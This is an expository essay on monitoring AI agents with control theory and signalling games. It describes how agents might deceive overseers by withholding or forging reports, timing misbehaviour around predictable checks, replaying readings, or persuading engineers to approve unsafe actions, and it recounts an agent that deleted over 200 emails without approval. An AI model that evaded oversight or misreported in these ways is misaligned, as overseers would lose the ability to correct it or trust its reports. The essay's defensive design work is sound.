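If no message can get lost, silence from the tank's sensor means that nothing has changed. If messages can get lost, a report may instead have gone missing. If an agent also decides whether to send reports, it may have withheld one.

Suppose the agent deletes a table in 5 percent of hours and should report it each time, and the channel loses 10 percent of messages. *Remote State Estimation over Unreliable Channels with Unreliable Feedback* (2025) gives the probability of silence as the loss rate plus the remaining share times the probability that nobody sent anything. Here that is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.95, or 95.5 percent. If the agent reports every deletion, the chance that it deleted a table during a silent hour is about 0.5 percent. If it withholds half of its reports, the chance is 2.8 percent. If it withholds all of them, the chance is 5 percent, the same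 as for any hour, so the engineer learns nothing from silence. She can measure the loss rate by sending test messages. The withholding rate is harder to measure, because an agent can answer every test and still withhold a report of a real deletion.

Accidental losses also cause problems. Xu, Mo and Xie (2018), in *Remote State Estimation with Stochastic Event-triggered Sensor Schedule*, show that the best estimate has to weigh every possible history of losses, and the number of histories doubles at each step. After ten minutes without a report there are 1,024, so they also offer approximations that need less computation. A lost report also makes the sensor's copy of the calculation wrong. The copy shows a gap of zero while the real gap keeps doubling, so the sensor stays silent when it should report. To prevent this, the designs of Khojasteh and colleagues let the sensor work out the controller's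 estimate from the corrections the controller makes. *Distributed Event-Based State Estimation for Networked Systems* (2017) argues that errors stay bounded if losses are rare enough, and in its tests a loss rate of 10 percent was tolerable.

### Heartbeats, outside triggers and polling

A heartbeat is a short message that the agent sends at regular times, whether or not the trigger has fired. If each heartbeat includes the number of reports so far, the engineer can tell when a report has gone missing. With a loss rate of 10 percent, a single missing heartbeat means little, but three in a row go missing by chance only once in a thousand. With hourly heartbeats, she needs about three hours to rule out chance with that confidence, and faster detection requires more messages. Heartbeats don't protect against withholding, because an agent that hides a deletion can keep sending them with a matching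 count.

The company can instead have software outside the agent decide when to send a report. The database software receives every deletion command, so it can notify the engineer directly, over a route that the agent can't block. If she receives no notification, she can again infer that nothing was deleted, whatever the agent chooses to mention. However, this method only covers events that somebody has defined in advance and that software can detect, such as table deletions, so it wouldn't alert her if the agent misunderstood its task.

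With polling, the engineer decides when to check the system and looks at it herself. If she checks every hour, an agent that knows the schedule can misbehave for ten minutes between checks and put things right before the next one. If she checks at random, with a one in sixty chance each minute, she catches a ten-minute lapse about 15 percent of the time and a two-hour lapse about 87 percent of the time. Those odds improve if the raw record keeps traces of a lapse after it ends.

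Evidence that predictable checks fail comes from people rather than AI agents. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) describes an experiment in Chile that randomized inspections of vendors during the September ban on selling hake, an endangered fish. Mystery shoppers checked what was really for sale. Vendors hid their hake, or kept it on ice and claimed it dated from August. Inspections on a predictable schedule were ineffective, while less frequent, unpredictable ones greatly reduced sales. More frequent inspections backfired because vendors learned the routine faster. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022), a later version of the study, reports the same pattern.

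The estimated benefit of unpredictable timing is smaller for American nursing homes. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) found that homes relaxed after an inspection and worked harder as the next one approached, and that patients' survival followed the same cycle. They estimate that unpredictable timing would increase effort as much as 12 percent more inspections would. An AI agent may not remember earlier polls, but it could still find the schedule in a configuration file.

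### An agent that decides when to ask

Coding agents decide for themselves whether to stop and ask a question. According to CFA UK, Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, its agent Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it. Much of the oversight on such tasks therefore begins only if the agent decides to ask.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive what the trigger should be. An agent that estimates its accuracy correctly should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − c/w, where c is the loss from asking and w is the loss from a wrong action. If a mistake is four times as bad as a question, the threshold is 75 percent. An agent that is right 60 percent of the time but believes it is right 80 percent of the time will then act, and its average loss will be 1.6 times the loss from asking.

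They then tested eight models on records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. The level of accuracy at which a model began to act more often than it asked varied widely. It was 53 percent for one model, while the fitted level for two others was above 100 percent, meaning they would usually ask even when certain. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66 percent of the 304 combinations of model and condition. All eight are weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these figures may not hold for newer agents.

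Training helped, within limits. One model made the right choice in 62 percent of cases at first, and in nearly all after the authors trained it to calculate the expected cost step by step. But its prompts included a figure for the prediction's likely accuracy. When the authors removed that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84 percent. It had learned to apply the threshold to the accuracy figure but not to estimate that figure itself. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proves a performance bound for agents that decide when to hand a task to a stronger model, and this bound also depends on how well the agent's confidence matches its results.

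An agent can also lose the instruction that tells it when to report. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete but to do nothing until she approved. The inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its working memory, and in doing so "it lost my original instruction", Yue wrote in a post quoted by Simon Willison. The agent deleted more than 200 emails, and she had to go to her computer to stop it (Çıtak, 2026, *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*). If the mail server had refused deletions without her confirmation, the request for approval would not have depended on the agent's memory.

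Reports, heartbeats and polls that arrive after an irreversible action are too late to prevent it, so the trigger must respond to the agent's proposed command before it runs. The rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) requires approval if the agent's estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if it costs more than a set amount. Any one of these conditions is enough, so even a confident agent must ask before it deletes a table.

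Such a gate reverses the effect of silence. The tank carries on when the controller receives no message, but a command at the gate waits until the engineer answers, so a lost message causes a delay rather than the loss of a table. An agent that reaches the gate at two in the morning may sit idle until she wakes up, and too many requests tire the person who answers them. The permission system, not the agent, should decide which commands are on the list, because an agent that misreads its task, as the one at PocketOS did, may see no reason to ask.

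## A supervisor that sees only some of the events

Whether a gate should allow a deletion depends on what happened earlier. Deleting a table is harmless if a backup exists but may be disastrous otherwise. The supervisory control of discrete-event systems, a branch of control theory that Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham founded in the 1980s, deals with rules about the order of events. It describes a system only by its possible events and the orders in which they can occur, without the kind of numbers that described the tank.

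The system produces events one at a time, and the string of events so far is its history. A supervisor watches and can forbid some events from coming next, but it can't make an event happen. Some events are unobservable, meaning the supervisor does not see them, and some are uncontrollable, meaning it cannot forbid them. An agent's commands are normally controllable, because the software that runs them can block them. Disk failures and the outcomes of commands already running are uncontrollable. The specification is the set of histories that the overseer accepts. If it contains a history, it also contains every earlier stage of that history.

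The central theorem is that a supervisor can allow exactly the accepted histories if and only if the specification is controllable and observable. Lin and Wonham developed observability in *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988). *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates the theorem in this form.

A specification is controllable if no uncontrollable event can turn an accepted history into an unacceptable one. It is observable if the supervisor never needs to treat two histories differently when they look the same to it. In symbols, let L be the set of all histories the system can produce, K the accepted ones, and P(s) what the supervisor sees of a history s. For all s and s′ in K, every uncontrollable event u and every controllable event c:

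Controllable: if su is in L, then su is in K.

Observable: if P(s) = P(s′), sc is in K and s′c is in L, then s′c is in K.

Both conditions are necessary because the supervisor can't stop u and has to make the same decision about c after s as after s′. They are also sufficient. The supervisor can permit a controllable event whenever that event is acceptable after some accepted history that fits what it has seen, because observability rules out the event being unacceptable after another such history.

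### Delete only after a backup

Suppose the only events are a backup, which runs on its own schedule, and a deletion, which the supervisor can forbid. The rule is "delete only after a backup".

| History so far | Seen if backups are invisible | Seen if backups are reported | Is deletion acceptable next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Backup | Nothing | Backup | Yes |

If a supervisor can't see backups, a history with a backup looks the same as one without, so it must make the same decision in both cases. It can either allow deletion even before the backup or forbid it even afterwards. No supervisor, however clever, can enforce the rule that deletion must wait for a backup. Whether the backup has happened is only one bit of information, but a channel that carries millions of bits doesn't help if none of them depends on the backup.

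One fix is to report the backup to the supervisor. The other is to forbid deletion altogether, so the specification allows only "nothing" and "backup". This stricter rule is observable because the right decision about deletion is the same in both rows, but the disk fills up with tables that the agent could have deleted safely.

Controllability fails if the agent can start a clean-up job that later deletes tables by itself. The supervisor cannot stop the deletions once the job is running, so it must block the job from starting until a backup exists. In general, a designer removes every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to an unacceptable state, and repeats this until nothing more needs removing. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, applied this method to an agent that releases software. They found that the supervisor needs a step it can still block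 after a rollout has started. Otherwise, the release could go live after an incident had frozen all releases. Splitting the rollout into two phases provides such a step.

This procedure always gives the least restrictive controllable rule, but observability has no such unique best repair. Suppose a backup exists at the start, and the supervisor can't see the agent overwrite it but can block overwriting in advance. The supervisor can forbid overwriting and permit deletion, or forbid deletion and permit overwriting. Either rule is safe, and neither is more permissive than the other. Permitting both events could destroy the last copy, so someone has to choose which freedom matters more.

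### Late and missing events

*Overview of Networked Control with Imperfect Communication Channels* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reviews versions of the theorem for networks that delay or lose messages. In these networks, the same history can lead to several reports. Designers usually assume a maximum delay, measured in time or in the number of later events, and treat a message that hasn't arrived by then as lost.

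Like a lost message at the gate, a late or missing report of the backup only holds up the deletion. The version of observability for such networks therefore requires only that at least one possible report justify each acceptable event. "Backup complete" justifies a deletion because that report never arrives unless a backup has happened.

The outcome changes if backups can expire and the rule allows deletion only while one exists. If a backup is made and then expires, a supervisor still waiting for the expiry notice has seen only the backup and would permit the deletion. Since an expiry notice may always be on its way, the supervisor can never confirm that a backup still exists, so the rule is unenforceable. Delay is therefore dangerous when an event withdraws permission, but not when it grants it.

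Late commands cause a similar problem. If the supervisor withdraws permission but the command arrives one event late, the agent can still delete the table under the old permission. Zhu and colleagues point out that a specification can fail for this reason even if every event is controllable.

Checking at the last moment avoids both problems. In Gu and Zhu's design, the gate can query the source of a release freeze for its current status before admitting a release, and no outside event may occur between the check and the action. Immediately before a deletion, the gate would have to query the backup store and lock the backup until the deletion is complete.

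### Forged and erased events

In *CA-Observability of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks*, Zheng, Shu and Lin (2026) consider event reports that an attacker can change. For each vulnerable event, the designer lists what the attacker could send in its place. An empty report erases the event, a different one replaces it, and a longer one adds events that never happened. The supervisor has the list but doesn't see which item the attacker chose.

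The strengthened condition, CA-observability, requires that whenever an event c is acceptable after an accepted history s, at least one report w that can follow s justifies c. A report w justifies c if c is acceptable after every accepted history that could have led to w and after which c can occur. A matching condition for commands treats an event as uncontrollable if the attacker can change the supervisor's decision about it. An earlier theorem by the same authors shows that a supervisor can keep the system within the specification under every listed attack, while leaving every accepted history possible in at least some cases, if and only if both conditions hold.

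Suppose the agent writes the log. It records that a backup job has started, and it can then add any number of "backup complete" entries or leave out a real one. Every log that can follow a successful backup can also follow a failed one, so the supervisor cannot tell whether the backup succeeded, and no report w, however detailed, justifies deletion. As before, the company can forbid deletion, or it can get evidence of the backup from a source the agent cannot write to, such as a signed confirmation that the storage service sends directly to the gate.

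Strictly, the condition requires only that the agent be unable to forge the confirmation. If the agent suppresses the confirmation, deletion stays forbidden, which is inconvenient but breaks no rule. Suppressing an expiry notice, however, is dangerous, while forging one only delays a deletion.

*Supervisory Control of Discrete-event Systems under Attacks* (Wakaiki, Tabuada and Hespanha, 2017) sets a higher standard by requiring that the attacker also be unable to make the supervisor refuse an acceptable event. The supervisor suspects that one of several logs is compromised but does not know which. When the attacker can only insert or erase entries, the rule is enforceable if, for every pair of suspect logs, it passes the ordinary observability test without that pair.

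Discarding two logs is necessary even when at most one is compromised, as their example shows. An intruder must complete a series of exploits to gain access, and a separate log records each exploit. If there are only two exploits, an entry in the first log alone is ambiguous. The entry may be forged and nothing happened, or the intruder may have completed both exploits and the second entry was erased. With three or more exploits, a completed series always leaves entries in at least two logs, while an innocent user can appear in at most one.

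By the same test, the supervisor can enforce the deletion rule exactly by majority vote if three independent sources report whether a backup exists and at most one is compromised. With only two sources, it can require both to confirm the backup. This prevents every unsafe deletion, but a single compromised source can block safe ones.

The designer must know which reports an attacker could alter. *Opacity of Discrete Event Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares an observer who knows that an attacker may have altered the reports with one who takes them at face value. In the paper's example, the attacker can replace one event with another, so that two different histories produce the same report. The informed observer cannot tell which history occurred, while the other feels certain and may be wrong. An engineer who believes every "backup complete" entry can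 make the same mistake.

Checking CA-observability can also require a lot of computation. The worst-case bound for the algorithm of Zheng, Shu and Lin grows with 2 to the power of 2<sup>n</sup>, where n is the number of states, including those that describe the attacks. For n = 5, that is more than four billion. The narrower test for inserted and erased entries takes only polynomial time, though building the supervisor can still take exponential time. If a specification fails the 2026 conditions, one can compute a stricter specification that a supervisor can enforce, though it may forbid more than necessary.

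### Replayed readings and watermarks

An attacker can also deceive an overseer with reports that were once true. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while the plant's monitoring system showed recordings of normal operation. *Synthesis of Sensor Deception Attacks at the Supervisory Layer of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues, 2020) mentions it as a well-known attack on a system that combines computers with physical processes. Recorded readings pass any check for implausible values. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) notes that replaying them also requires no detailed knowledge of the system.

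One defence is a watermark. The overseer adds a small, secret random disturbance to its commands and checks whether the readings respond as they should given the system's dynamics. Suppose the doubling tank's controller receives exact readings. Each minute, in addition to its usual correction, it warms or cools the tank by half a degree according to a secret coin toss. If natural disturbances are equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1 degree, the next genuine reading will be off target in the direction of the toss 75 percent of the time. A recording will match the new tosses half of the time. If the controller collects 100 readings and raises the alarm when fewer than 63 match, it will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time, whether the readings are genuine or recorded.

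A hundred minutes is far too long for a tank whose deviation doubles every minute. If the controller instead uses a disturbance of just over 1 degree, which is larger than any natural one, every genuine reading matches the toss. A single mismatch then proves that the readings are false, and it takes two false readings on average to get one. However, the larger disturbance raises the tank's normal limit from 1 degree to just over 2. Detection may also come late, since the tank can be about 10 degrees off by the second false reading.

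Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, look for the best trade-off between control performance and detection when the controller must learn the system's parameters as it runs. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) designs the watermark and the controller together, instead of adding noise to a finished controller. Other schemes reduce the loss of control performance by applying the watermark only periodically. Some mark the readings before transmission and remove the mark on arrival, so that it doesn't affect the plant. Timestamps are another defence against replay.

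A watermark protects the overseer only if whoever supplies the readings doesn't know it. An agent that carries out the overseer's commands would see the disturbance. For the database, the engineer could write a random number into a test table shortly before the backup, restore the backup on another machine, and look for the number. An old backup would not contain it, so finding the number shows that the backup is recent, but not that it includes the orders table.

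### What an AI agent's supervisor needs

In Gu and Zhu's design, the supervisor sits between a language model and its tools. The model proposes a tool call as text, and trusted software translates it into an event. The call runs only if the event is possible in the current state, the supervisor permits it, and a separate check accepts the call's arguments. If a hidden instruction in a document leads the model to attempt a deployment without approval, the call fails because no approval exists. Each deployment also uses up one approval, so the agent cannot reuse an old one, as it could if the software only checked for an "approved" flag.

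Gu and Zhu prove that safety in the model carries over to the running system under four assumptions. The model must start in a state that matches reality, each real step must match a step in the model, the list of forbidden states must include every dangerous situation, and no action or outside event may bypass the software. Because they assume that the supervisor sees the model's whole state, they do not need the observability condition. A sandbox can stop the agent from bypassing the software, but it cannot make an outside service report an incident. The software stops and calls a human if it receives an event that the model does not allow at that point, but an unreported event does not trigger this stop.

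They consider translating text into events the part most prone to error. If the software maps a command that deletes the production database onto the event for deleting a test copy, the agent can destroy the real data without breaking a rule in the model.

An AI agent may also try again after a refusal, and each attempt requires another call to the language model. In one example, the agent can finish a task directly or first enter a harmless state from which it can attempt a forbidden action. Suppose it proposes this detour half of the time and, once there, proposes the forbidden action 90 percent of the time. The most permissive safe supervisor allows the detour and refuses the forbidden action, and the task takes six calls on average. A stricter supervisor that refuses the detour reduces the average to two. Both supervisors are safe whatever the agent proposes, so a rough estimate of how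 often it proposes each action can be enough to choose between them.

These methods need a finite list of events and a written specification. A permission system has both, but an instruction such as "sort out the customer complaints" has neither. Permitted events can also cause harm. Gu and Zhu's guarantee does not cover data leaks through permitted calls or cases in which a person approves something malicious. For an open-ended task, a company can still write rules for the few commands that do irreversible damage and leave the rest of the work unmodeled, as long as the agent has no other way to do the same damage.

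## A reporter whose interests differ from the overseer's

The conditions for forged logs had to hold against every report on the designer's list, whatever the attacker was trying to achieve. An agent with a known aim is easier to deal with. If it always gains from permission to continue, the engineer can discount its good news and believe its bad news. How much more she can learn depends on whether she can verify its messages and whether it has committed to a reporting rule. Frechette (2017) classifies the main economic models by these two properties. In cheap talk, the engineer can't verify the messages and the agent hasn't committed to a rule. In disclosure models, the agent can withhold evidence but not forge it. In Bayesian persuasion, it commits to a rule before it knows what it will have to report. The basic versions of all three models assume that the engineer knows the agent's aim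 and reasons correctly from it.

### Messages that are free and uncheckable

Suppose the agent asks the engineer each night for a share of the server's spare capacity. The share x that its work needs is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the agent knows x. The engineer wants to grant exactly x, but the agent does best with x + 0.05. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the grant and its own target.

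Exact reports cannot stay honest when the agent wants more than it needs. If the overseer takes the numbers at face value, an agent that needs 0.40 but wants 0.45 will ask for 0.45. If she subtracts 0.05 from every request, it will ask for 0.50, and a larger discount only leads to a larger request. Vaguer reports can stay honest, because when there are few messages to choose from, even the smallest exaggeration may get the agent more than it wants.

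*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that in every equilibrium, the reporter divides the range of x into intervals and in effect reveals only which one contains x. An equilibrium here is a rule for reporting and a rule for responding such that neither side gains by changing its own. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identified mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

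An engineer who hears an interval grants its midpoint. At the boundary between two intervals, the agent must be indifferent between the two messages, so its target there has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. With a bias of b and boundaries a<sub>0</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub> and so on, this gives

a<sub>i+1</sub> − a<sub>i</sub> = a<sub>i</sub> − a<sub>i−1</sub> + 4b

For b = 0.05, each interval is 0.2 longer than the one below it, and three fit between 0 and 1:

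| Message | Share needed | Share granted |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

An agent that needs 0.40 would like 0.45. Since 0.30 is closer to 0.45 than 0.73 is, it truthfully sends "medium". A fourth interval doesn't fit, because even if the first had no length, the other three would have lengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2.

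The tank's sensor also replaced exact values with labels, but its designer chose the ranges and could add more. Here a wider channel wouldn't help, because a fourth word would go unused or lead to the same grant as one of the other three. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2021), in *Signaling Games in Multiple Dimensions*, stress that the reporter quantizes even when nothing restricts communication. The ranges are also worse than those a designer would choose, since the vaguest message covers the largest requests. Three equal ranges would leave a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.096, whereas these three leave 0.126.

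In this example the bias alone determines how many messages can be credible. There can be n of them only if 2n(n − 1)b is less than 1:

| Bias | Most credible messages | Typical error | Typical error with as many equal ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.057 | 0.041 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.126 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.176 | 0.144 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.289 | 0.289 |

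When the agent's bias is a quarter of the scale, its words carry no information. The table shows the best case for each bias, but there is always an equilibrium in which the agent talks at random and the engineer ignores it.

An agent that reports on several matters at once may be able to convey more information. Suppose it has two independent jobs and wants 0.05 too much for each. The two exaggerations cancel in the difference between the jobs' needs, so the agent has no reason to misstate that difference and can report it exactly. Kazıklı and colleagues derive the conditions under which such equilibria exist, which depend on the direction of the bias and the shape of the distribution. Where they exist, the conflict of interest puts no upper limit on the rate of communication. The engineer may therefore get a more reliable answer by asking how much more one job needs than the other, instead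 of asking what each needs.

### Committing to a rule

The agent is also worse off because the engineer can't take its reports at face value. If it could report x exactly and she believed it, its expected loss would be 0.0025. With three messages, the loss is 0.018, about seven times as much. Exaggerating doesn't raise the average grant, which is 0.5 under any reporting rule that the engineer understands. An agent that could commit to a rule would therefore choose to reveal everything, as Kazıklı and colleagues note.

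Commitment is less benign when the overseer faces a yes-or-no decision. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate and must then report the result truthfully to a judge. The same numbers fit an agent that needs an engineer's approval for its actions. Suppose 30 percent of proposed actions are safe, the engineer approves any action she considers at least 50 percent likely to be safe, and the agent wants approval every time. She rejects everything if she gets no report, and approves only the safe 30 percent if the report is fully informative.

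The agent does best with a rule that labels every safe action and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones "safe". The label then covers 60 percent of all actions, and half of those are unsafe. The engineer knows this but still approves the labeled actions, because 50 percent confidence is just enough for her to approve.

Probability theory requires only that the engineer's confidence, averaged over all reports, equal the base rate of 30 percent. The agent's rule meets this requirement because her confidence is 0.5 for 60 percent of reports and 0 for the rest, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The agent would win fewer approvals if her confidence were above the bar for actions she approves or above zero for actions she rejects. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a reporter never needs more messages than the receiver has choices, so this one-bit report wins as many approvals as any longer one could. It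 is worthless to the engineer, who decides correctly 70 percent of the time, as she would by rejecting every action without reading the report.

If the share of safe actions is p and the bar is a higher number t, the agent can win approval for a share p/t of its actions:

| Confidence required | Actions approved | Unsafe share of approvals | Unsafe actions approved per 1,000 proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
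| 50% | 60% | 50% | 300 |
| 75% | 40% | 25% | 100 |
| 90% | 33% | 10% | 33 |
| 99% | 30% | 1% | 3 |

In this model, a higher bar for approval blocks no safe actions, because the agent adapts its rule to meet it. Even an engineer who would be content with 50 percent confidence that an action is safe does better by announcing a bar of 90 percent and keeping to it. This works only if she refuses actions she considers 80 percent likely to be safe, the agent knows the bar when it settles on a rule, and the agent can produce strong enough evidence. If its best test never justifies more than 85 percent confidence, a 90 percent bar stops all work.

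The bar has a different effect when most actions are safe. If 95 percent of actions are safe and the bar is 90 percent, the engineer approves by default, so telling her anything can only lower the agent's chance of approval. The agent does best by reporting nothing, and one in twenty of her approvals is wrong. She needs a bar above the base rate of safe actions to learn anything from such an agent.

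Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a reporter who can commit to a reporting rule does at least as well as under any other form of communication. The approval rates in the table are therefore also upper limits for cheap talk and disclosure, provided the engineer knows the base rate and understands the reporting rule.

### Does training commit an agent?

Once training ends, a model's weights are fixed, and they determine how likely it is to write each report in each situation. In that sense, the model follows a rule that it cannot revise in response to particular events. But the rule may distinguish between situations that look the same to the engineer, such as a test and a real task, so the model's reports in tests may not show how it reports on real tasks.

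She also has to know the rule, and nobody can work it out just by inspecting the model's weights. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) studies a receiver who must learn the rule from experience. In each round she acts on her current estimate of what the message means and then finds out the truth. The paper's bound on the sender's loss from her uncertainty grows as her beliefs approach the point where she would change her decision. The 60 percent rule puts her beliefs exactly at that point.

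Suppose the engineer has learned which of 100 past "safe" labels were correct, and trusts new ones only if at least 50 were. If half of such labels are correct in the long run, there is only about a 54 percent chance that she will trust them, so the agent can expect approval for about 32 percent of its actions instead of 60 percent. Under a more honest rule, where 60 percent of the "safe" labels are correct, that chance rises to about 98 percent and the agent can expect approval for 49 percent of its actions. Checking reports against outcomes thus gives even a self-interested agent a reason to be more informative, but only in cases where the overseer eventually learns the truth.

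A reporter may also be only partly committed to its reporting rule. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank issues its official report with some probability and otherwise releases whatever message the country's leader wants. The firm that reads the message can't tell which it received. In a laboratory version that Frechette presents, senders can revise their message after seeing the facts, but the revision only sometimes takes effect.

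Suppose the engineer's agent normally tells the truth but sometimes calls an action safe regardless of the facts. With a bar of 50 percent, she can still act on "safe" if this happens at most 43 percent of the time. With a bar of 90 percent, the limit is just under 5 percent. Above that limit, she has to reject everything, including the safe actions. A strict overseer therefore needs much stronger evidence that the agent keeps to its rule.

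Persuasion theory also assumes that the receiver adjusts to whatever rule the sender chooses, but a grader in training may not. If the grader always takes "safe" at face value, the agent's best rule is to call everything safe, which wins approval every time. The 60 percent ceiling therefore holds only if the grader would notice such a rule and adjust to it.

### What a misaligned sender leaves its receiver

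An engineer who has to make many such judgments at once may do better than the one-action example suggests, and Yachbes and Tardos (2026) calculate how much better in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*. In the database example, suppose she must classify n tables as expendable or needed. She scores a point for each table she classifies correctly. The agent, which sees which tables are needed and commits to a reporting rule, scores a point for each table she calls expendable, whether or not it is.

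Let R<sub>0</sub> be her expected score without any report. Under any rule that is optimal for the agent, her expected score is at most

(n + R<sub>0</sub>)/2

Guessing from base rates gets at least half of the tables right, so this is never more than 1.5 times R<sub>0</sub>. With ten tables, each 30 percent likely to be expendable, she expects 7 points without a report, at most 8.5 with this agent's report, and 10 with an honest agent's.

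The proof begins by adding her score to the agent's. Both can score on the same table only if it is expendable, so their expected total is at most n plus the expected number of expendable tables, which is 13 in the example. Her expected score is therefore at most this bound on the total minus the agent's expected score.

The next step is to find a rule that guarantees the agent a reasonable score. The agent draws an imaginary set of tables from the same distribution as the real one and shows her both, without saying which is which. A table that is expendable in either version has at least a 50 percent chance of being expendable in reality, so she calls it expendable (the model resolves ties in the agent's favour). If a table's probability of being expendable is p, she calls it expendable with probability 2p − p<sup>2</sup>, or 0.51 in the example. The agent can therefore guarantee itself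 5.1 points, which leaves her at most 7.9. The general formula gives a looser bound of 8.5 because it has to cover every value of p.

If the ten tables are independent, the agent applies the 60 percent rule to each one separately, and she gains nothing over the 7 points she started with. She can gain only if the tables are correlated, because a misleading statement about one table may then reveal something about another. Yachbes and Tardos construct a case with six items in which her score is 39/31 (about 1.26) times what it would be without a report, so the best general constant lies between 1.26 and 1.5. They also prove an upper limit on her gain that shrinks as the items get closer to independent.

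The figure of 3/2 is an upper limit on how useful the report can be, despite the word "guarantees" in the paper's title. The engineer can be sure only that she will do no worse on average with the report than without it. This depends on her knowing the agent's rule, since an engineer who misreads the labels can do worse than one who ignores them.

### Biased sensors

Some sensors prefer a weaker or stronger response to the facts than the controller does. Munif, Varma and Lasaulce (2026), in *Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch*, consider a committed sensor that wants the controller's estimate to equal a times the true value. If a is 0.6, for example, it would like the controller to respond to only 60 percent of any deviation. They prove that such a sensor reveals everything if a is above 1/2 and nothing if a is below 1/2. Apart from a constant, its expected loss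 is

(1 − 2a) · E[u<sup>2</sup>]

where E[u<sup>2</sup>] is the mean square of the controller's estimate u. Better information makes the estimate vary more, which the sensor welcomes only if 1 − 2a is negative.

A small change in aims can therefore make a sensor reveal nothing. If it observes several independent quantities and has a different value of a for each, it reports some exactly and hides the others. An agent with such aims might give exact figures for disk space and none for customer complaints, so its accuracy about disk space would not be evidence that it is candid about complaints.

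The biases of many reporters do not always average out. Farokhi, Teixeira and Langbort (2014), in *Estimation with Strategic Sensors*, found an equilibrium in which more sensors make the estimate worse. In their model, each sensor knows the true value and wants the receiver's estimate to equal that value plus a private amount, which differs from sensor to sensor. One of their examples is the traffic app Waze, where a shopkeeper might under-report nearby travel times to bring more drivers past the shop.

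If the true value and the private amounts all have a variance of 1, the receiver's mean squared error is 1 without any reports. One sensor's report lowers it to 0.28, but the error rises to 0.43 with two sensors and 0.79 with ten. A single sensor gives its private amount about 0.6 times as much weight as the truth. With ten sensors, each has a tenth of the influence on the average, so it compensates by giving its private amount about 6 times as much weight as the truth. Averaging ten independent private amounts divides their variance by ten, but giving each one ten times the weight multiplies it by a hundred. If each of the ten had used the single sensor's weighting, the error would have fallen to 0.04.

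The result holds for sensors that mix truth and preference in fixed proportions and know how many others are reporting. Less sophisticated sensors do less damage. When each sensor assumes that the others will copy its policy, which Farokhi and colleagues call herding, adding sensors improves the estimate. A company with ten agents reporting on a shared server therefore cannot tell from their number alone whether the average of their reports is better than a single report.

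### Evidence that an agent can withhold but not forge

The engineer is in a stronger position when the agent's claims come with proof. Suppose test software gives every backup a signed score from 0 to 10. The agent can show her the score or withhold it, but can't change it. It always wants her to think well of the backup.

If she treated silence as an average score of 5, every agent with a higher score would show it. Silence would then mean a score from 0 to 5, with an average of 2.5, so agents with 3, 4 or 5 would show theirs too. The average among silent agents would fall to 1, and an agent with a 2 would show it. In the end only agents with a 0 would stay silent, so she would learn the score in every case. Economists call this unravelling. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces models of verifiable disclosure to Grossman and Milgrom, who both published on them in 1981. Some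 statements fall between talk with no consequences for lying and proof that can't be forged. An agent can falsify them, but doing so has a downside, such as the risk that a spot check leads to a penalty.

Overseeing an agent through unravelling takes little effort, since the engineer only has to be sceptical. But it works only if she knows that a score exists. If the test software sometimes crashes without producing one, an agent with a score of 1 can stay silent and pass for an agent that has no score to report.

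Unravelling also doesn't stop the agent from choosing a weak test. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their results are unchanged if the reporter may conceal findings, as long as the receiver knows which test the reporter ran and can verify any findings it discloses. The receiver's scepticism pushes the agent to disclose the result, but the agent can still pick a test that every safe action and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones pass. The company can prevent this by prescribing the test. Advance registration, which major medical journals require for randomized trials, at least stops a researcher from changing the design once results come in.

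### How a length limit excuses omissions

Now suppose the software runs ten signed checks on a system that is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound system has a 90 percent chance of passing each check, and a faulty one has a 50 percent chance. If the report has room for all ten results, unravelling works as before. The agent shows every pass, and the engineer counts each missing result as a failure.

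If there is room for only three results, the agent shows three passes whenever it has them. A faulty system has at least three passes 94.5 percent of the time, so seeing three passes raises the engineer's confidence that the system is sound only from 50 to 51 percent. She can't infer from the seven missing results that the agent is hiding failures, because an honest agent with ten passes would also have had to leave out seven.

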